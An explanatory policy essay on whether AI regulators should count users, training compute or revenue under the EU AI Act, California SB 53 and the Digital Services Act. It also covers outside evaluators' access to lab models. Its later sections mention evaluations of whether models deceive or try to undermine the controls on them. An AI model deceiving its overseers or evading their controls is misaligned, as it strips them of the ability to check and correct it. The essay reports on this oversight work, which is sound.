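Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong answer to one health question in a million, and that each user asks ten such questions a year. It would give 3,000 dangerous answers a year if it had 300 million users, but only one every 20 years if it had 5,000.

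Misuse depends on both capability and uptake. If one person in ten million would try to build a weapon with AI (another invented figure), a model with 100 million users has about ten such users, and a model with 5,000 users almost certainly has none. But the model adds to the danger from those ten people only if it is capable enough to help them, and having few official users offers little protection if somebody steals the model and publishes it. Regulators therefore need to know what a model can do before they can conclude much from its user numbers.

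A single product's user count is also a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, which depends on how much work people hand over to all AI systems combined. Röttger and colleagues leave job effects out of their study because the EU's AI Act regulates individual models. They also leave out models used in settings like hospitals and financial systems, where a few operators can affect millions of people who never use the model.

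### What three laws count

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. This threshold is a proxy for capability, and it doesn't account for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year (an invented rate), a capability that takes 2 × 10^25 operations today would fall below the threshold in about eight months. The threshold also leaves out the computing that reasoning models use when they answer. The Commission can change it to keep up with such developments.

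The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and benchmark results. But the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion, for which the Act sets no figure.

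The threshold of 10,000 businesses is a proxy for exposure, and reaching it does not automatically classify the model as a systemic risk. It is a crude measure because a two-person shop and a bank with 50,000 staff each count once. It also counts businesses to which the model "has been made available", so a company could pass 10,000 by adding a model to software its customers already have, even if few of them ever use the model.

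If the Commission designated a weak but popular model, the model would face duties written mainly for other dangers. For example, protecting it from theft would do nothing about political bias. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice that explains these duties and found that its four main risks all came from frontier capabilities. But they note that developers could include tests for bias in the risk reports they have to write.

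California's SB 53 uses both training compute and revenue to determine which AI developers it regulates and how strictly. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. A California State Assembly analysis describes the law's targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

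The 10^26 figure is a proxy for capability and has the same weaknesses as the European threshold. The revenue figure is a proxy for the ability to bear costs, since a company with $500 million in sales can afford safety staff and lawyers. But it misses developers with plenty of investors' money but few customers, and it lags behind growth. A developer with revenue of $480 million in 2026 that grew twelvefold the next year, as Anthropic did in the year to the third quarter of 2026, would take in about $5.8 billion in 2027 but would not count as large until January 2028.

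Both numbers in SB 53 can apply to a model that has no users. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing or storing a model, as well as from using or deploying it. This definition suits dangers that exist before release, such as theft.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and Slaughter and May (2026) put the deadline for compliance in January 2027. The threshold is a proxy for exposure, but it doesn't measure how much each person uses the service, and it does not change when a company replaces the underlying model with a much more capable one.

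### A strong model with few users and a weak one with many

Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of measure matters. The first took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer, which has yearly revenue of $2 billion, gives it only to 5,000 people at selected partner organisations, much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The second took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and is free inside a messaging app. It has 300 million users, including 60 million in the EU, along with 20,000 European business users. Its developer has revenue of $300 million.

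| Threshold | What it stands for | Strong model, few users | Weak model, many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: 10^25 operations | Capability | Above | Below |
| AI Act: 10,000 business users | Exposure | Below | Above |
| SB 53: 10^26 operations | Capability | Above | Below |
| SB 53: $500 million revenue | Ability to bear costs | Above | Below |
| Digital Services Act: 45 million monthly users | Exposure | Below | Above, if the service is a platform or search engine |

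A regulator who relied only on user thresholds would have no reason to examine the strong model, even if it could find security flaws in most of the world's software. Computing thresholds alone would give a regulator no reason to check the health advice that the weak model gives to 300 million people.

Revenue measures neither kind of danger. The strong model's developer would escape most of SB 53's duties if it earned $100 million instead of $2 billion, even with the same model. SB 53 wouldn't cover the weak model's developer even at $2 billion in revenue, because the model is below the computing threshold. A revenue threshold can fairly spare small companies some paperwork, but regulators shouldn't treat it as a measure of risk.

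### The case for counting users

Companies that run chatbots already know how many people use them each month, and Röttger and colleagues expect regular reporting to cost little once a company has set it up. No one had to test the model to establish that ChatGPT's reported user numbers had passed the European threshold. According to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025 and later reported around 159 million.

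A large user base is also hard to hide, whereas a company can keep a model secret for months. Investors, advertisers and rivals would all notice a product with 100 million users, and a company that wants to attract investors or advertisers has reasons to publicise its numbers.

Capability tests are expensive, and experts disagree about the results. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer register gains. In the same report, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

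*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. If a legal duty began at exactly two, the company and its regulator could argue for years about a difference that nobody can measure.

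METR and Anthropic also differed over what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a dispute is unlikely when the test is whether a figure of 159 million exceeds a threshold of 45 million.

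### Why a clear number is not enough

The Commission still took about ten months after the October 2025 disclosure to designate ChatGPT, although the reported figure was already more than two and a half times the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the delay arose because the Commission had to decide whether a service that composes answers, instead of listing links, is a search engine. In April 2026 a spokesman still said that language models needed a "case-by-case" analysis, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 while the Commission was deciding.

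Counting the users of a particular model is harder than counting the users of an app. ChatGPT chooses between models automatically, so most people could not say in a survey which one answered them. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys partly for this reason, and reject downloads and web searches because these measure popularity, not use. The remaining source is the companies' own records. An outsider can confirm that an app has tens of millions of users, but not that a particular model has 46 million rather than 44 million.

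Sales to other software companies can also hide how many people use a model. Suppose a developer has 9,000 business customers, and one of them runs an app with 50 million users on the developer's model. The developer can truthfully report 9,000 customers and leave out the app's users. Röttger and colleagues propose requiring the app's operator to report its users too, and having a regulator add up the totals for each model every month. They expect the effect of counting some people twice to be negligible.

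Theft and loss of control can happen before a model has any users, so counting users more accurately would not help with them. Instead of choosing between user counts and tests that experts dispute, regulators can measure the computation used to train a model. Developers have to plan this computation before training begins, and their contracts and bills provide a record of it. It is an imperfect measure of capability, but it is available before the model is, and regulators can use it to decide which models need expensive testing.

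Wide use of an AI product is a good reason to add checks. Regulators have good grounds to examine a chatbot with 45 million users for bias, dangerous errors and user dependence, even if it took little computing to build. But a small user base is no reason to skip tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a bank.

### What overseers need from inside the companies

To judge dangers that exist before release, overseers need to know how developers use AI in their own work, how capable their unreleased models are, and how they divide computing power between customers and research. User numbers can mislead overseers about these dangers. If a developer moved a third of its machines from serving customers to research and raised prices to reduce demand, its user numbers would fall while its research sped up.

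Developers rarely publish this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. The company instead lets outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Several such arrangements began in 2026.

The broadest assessment was a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside these companies between 16 February and 16 March. It chose a set period instead of waiting for a product launch, so it could assess models that no customer had used.

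METR's later work at Anthropic was more thorough. METR's list of what the company provided, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes the amount of computing used in each area of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR also saw staffing data and surveys of employees. This information covers much of what user numbers leave out. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic's redactions meant the public saw much less than METR did.

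In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions. Such continuous access suits a fast-moving company better than a yearly visit does, because a model that staff start using in March may have a successor by June.

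OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

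Two of the four projects show how specific the access is. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including when OpenAI's own staff use the models. These are important questions about loss of control, but a regulator could not learn from the answers how OpenAI divides its computing power.

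Even the agreed questions may go unanswered. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave the evaluators unable to reach a definite finding. The public knows this because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

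All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and a redacted public report gives regulators no more information than it gives anyone else. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence from Anthropic. SB 53 offers a more routine method, requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, but the weakness of this method is that they write the summaries themselves.

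A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring each developer to file the same few figures every quarter and letting evaluators with inside access check them. The figures might be the best internal model's score on a fixed set of tests, the share of computing used for research, and the share of research that AI agents do. These would be harder to define than monthly users, and companies would argue about the definitions, but they would give overseers regular, comparable data on dangers that exist before a model has any users.
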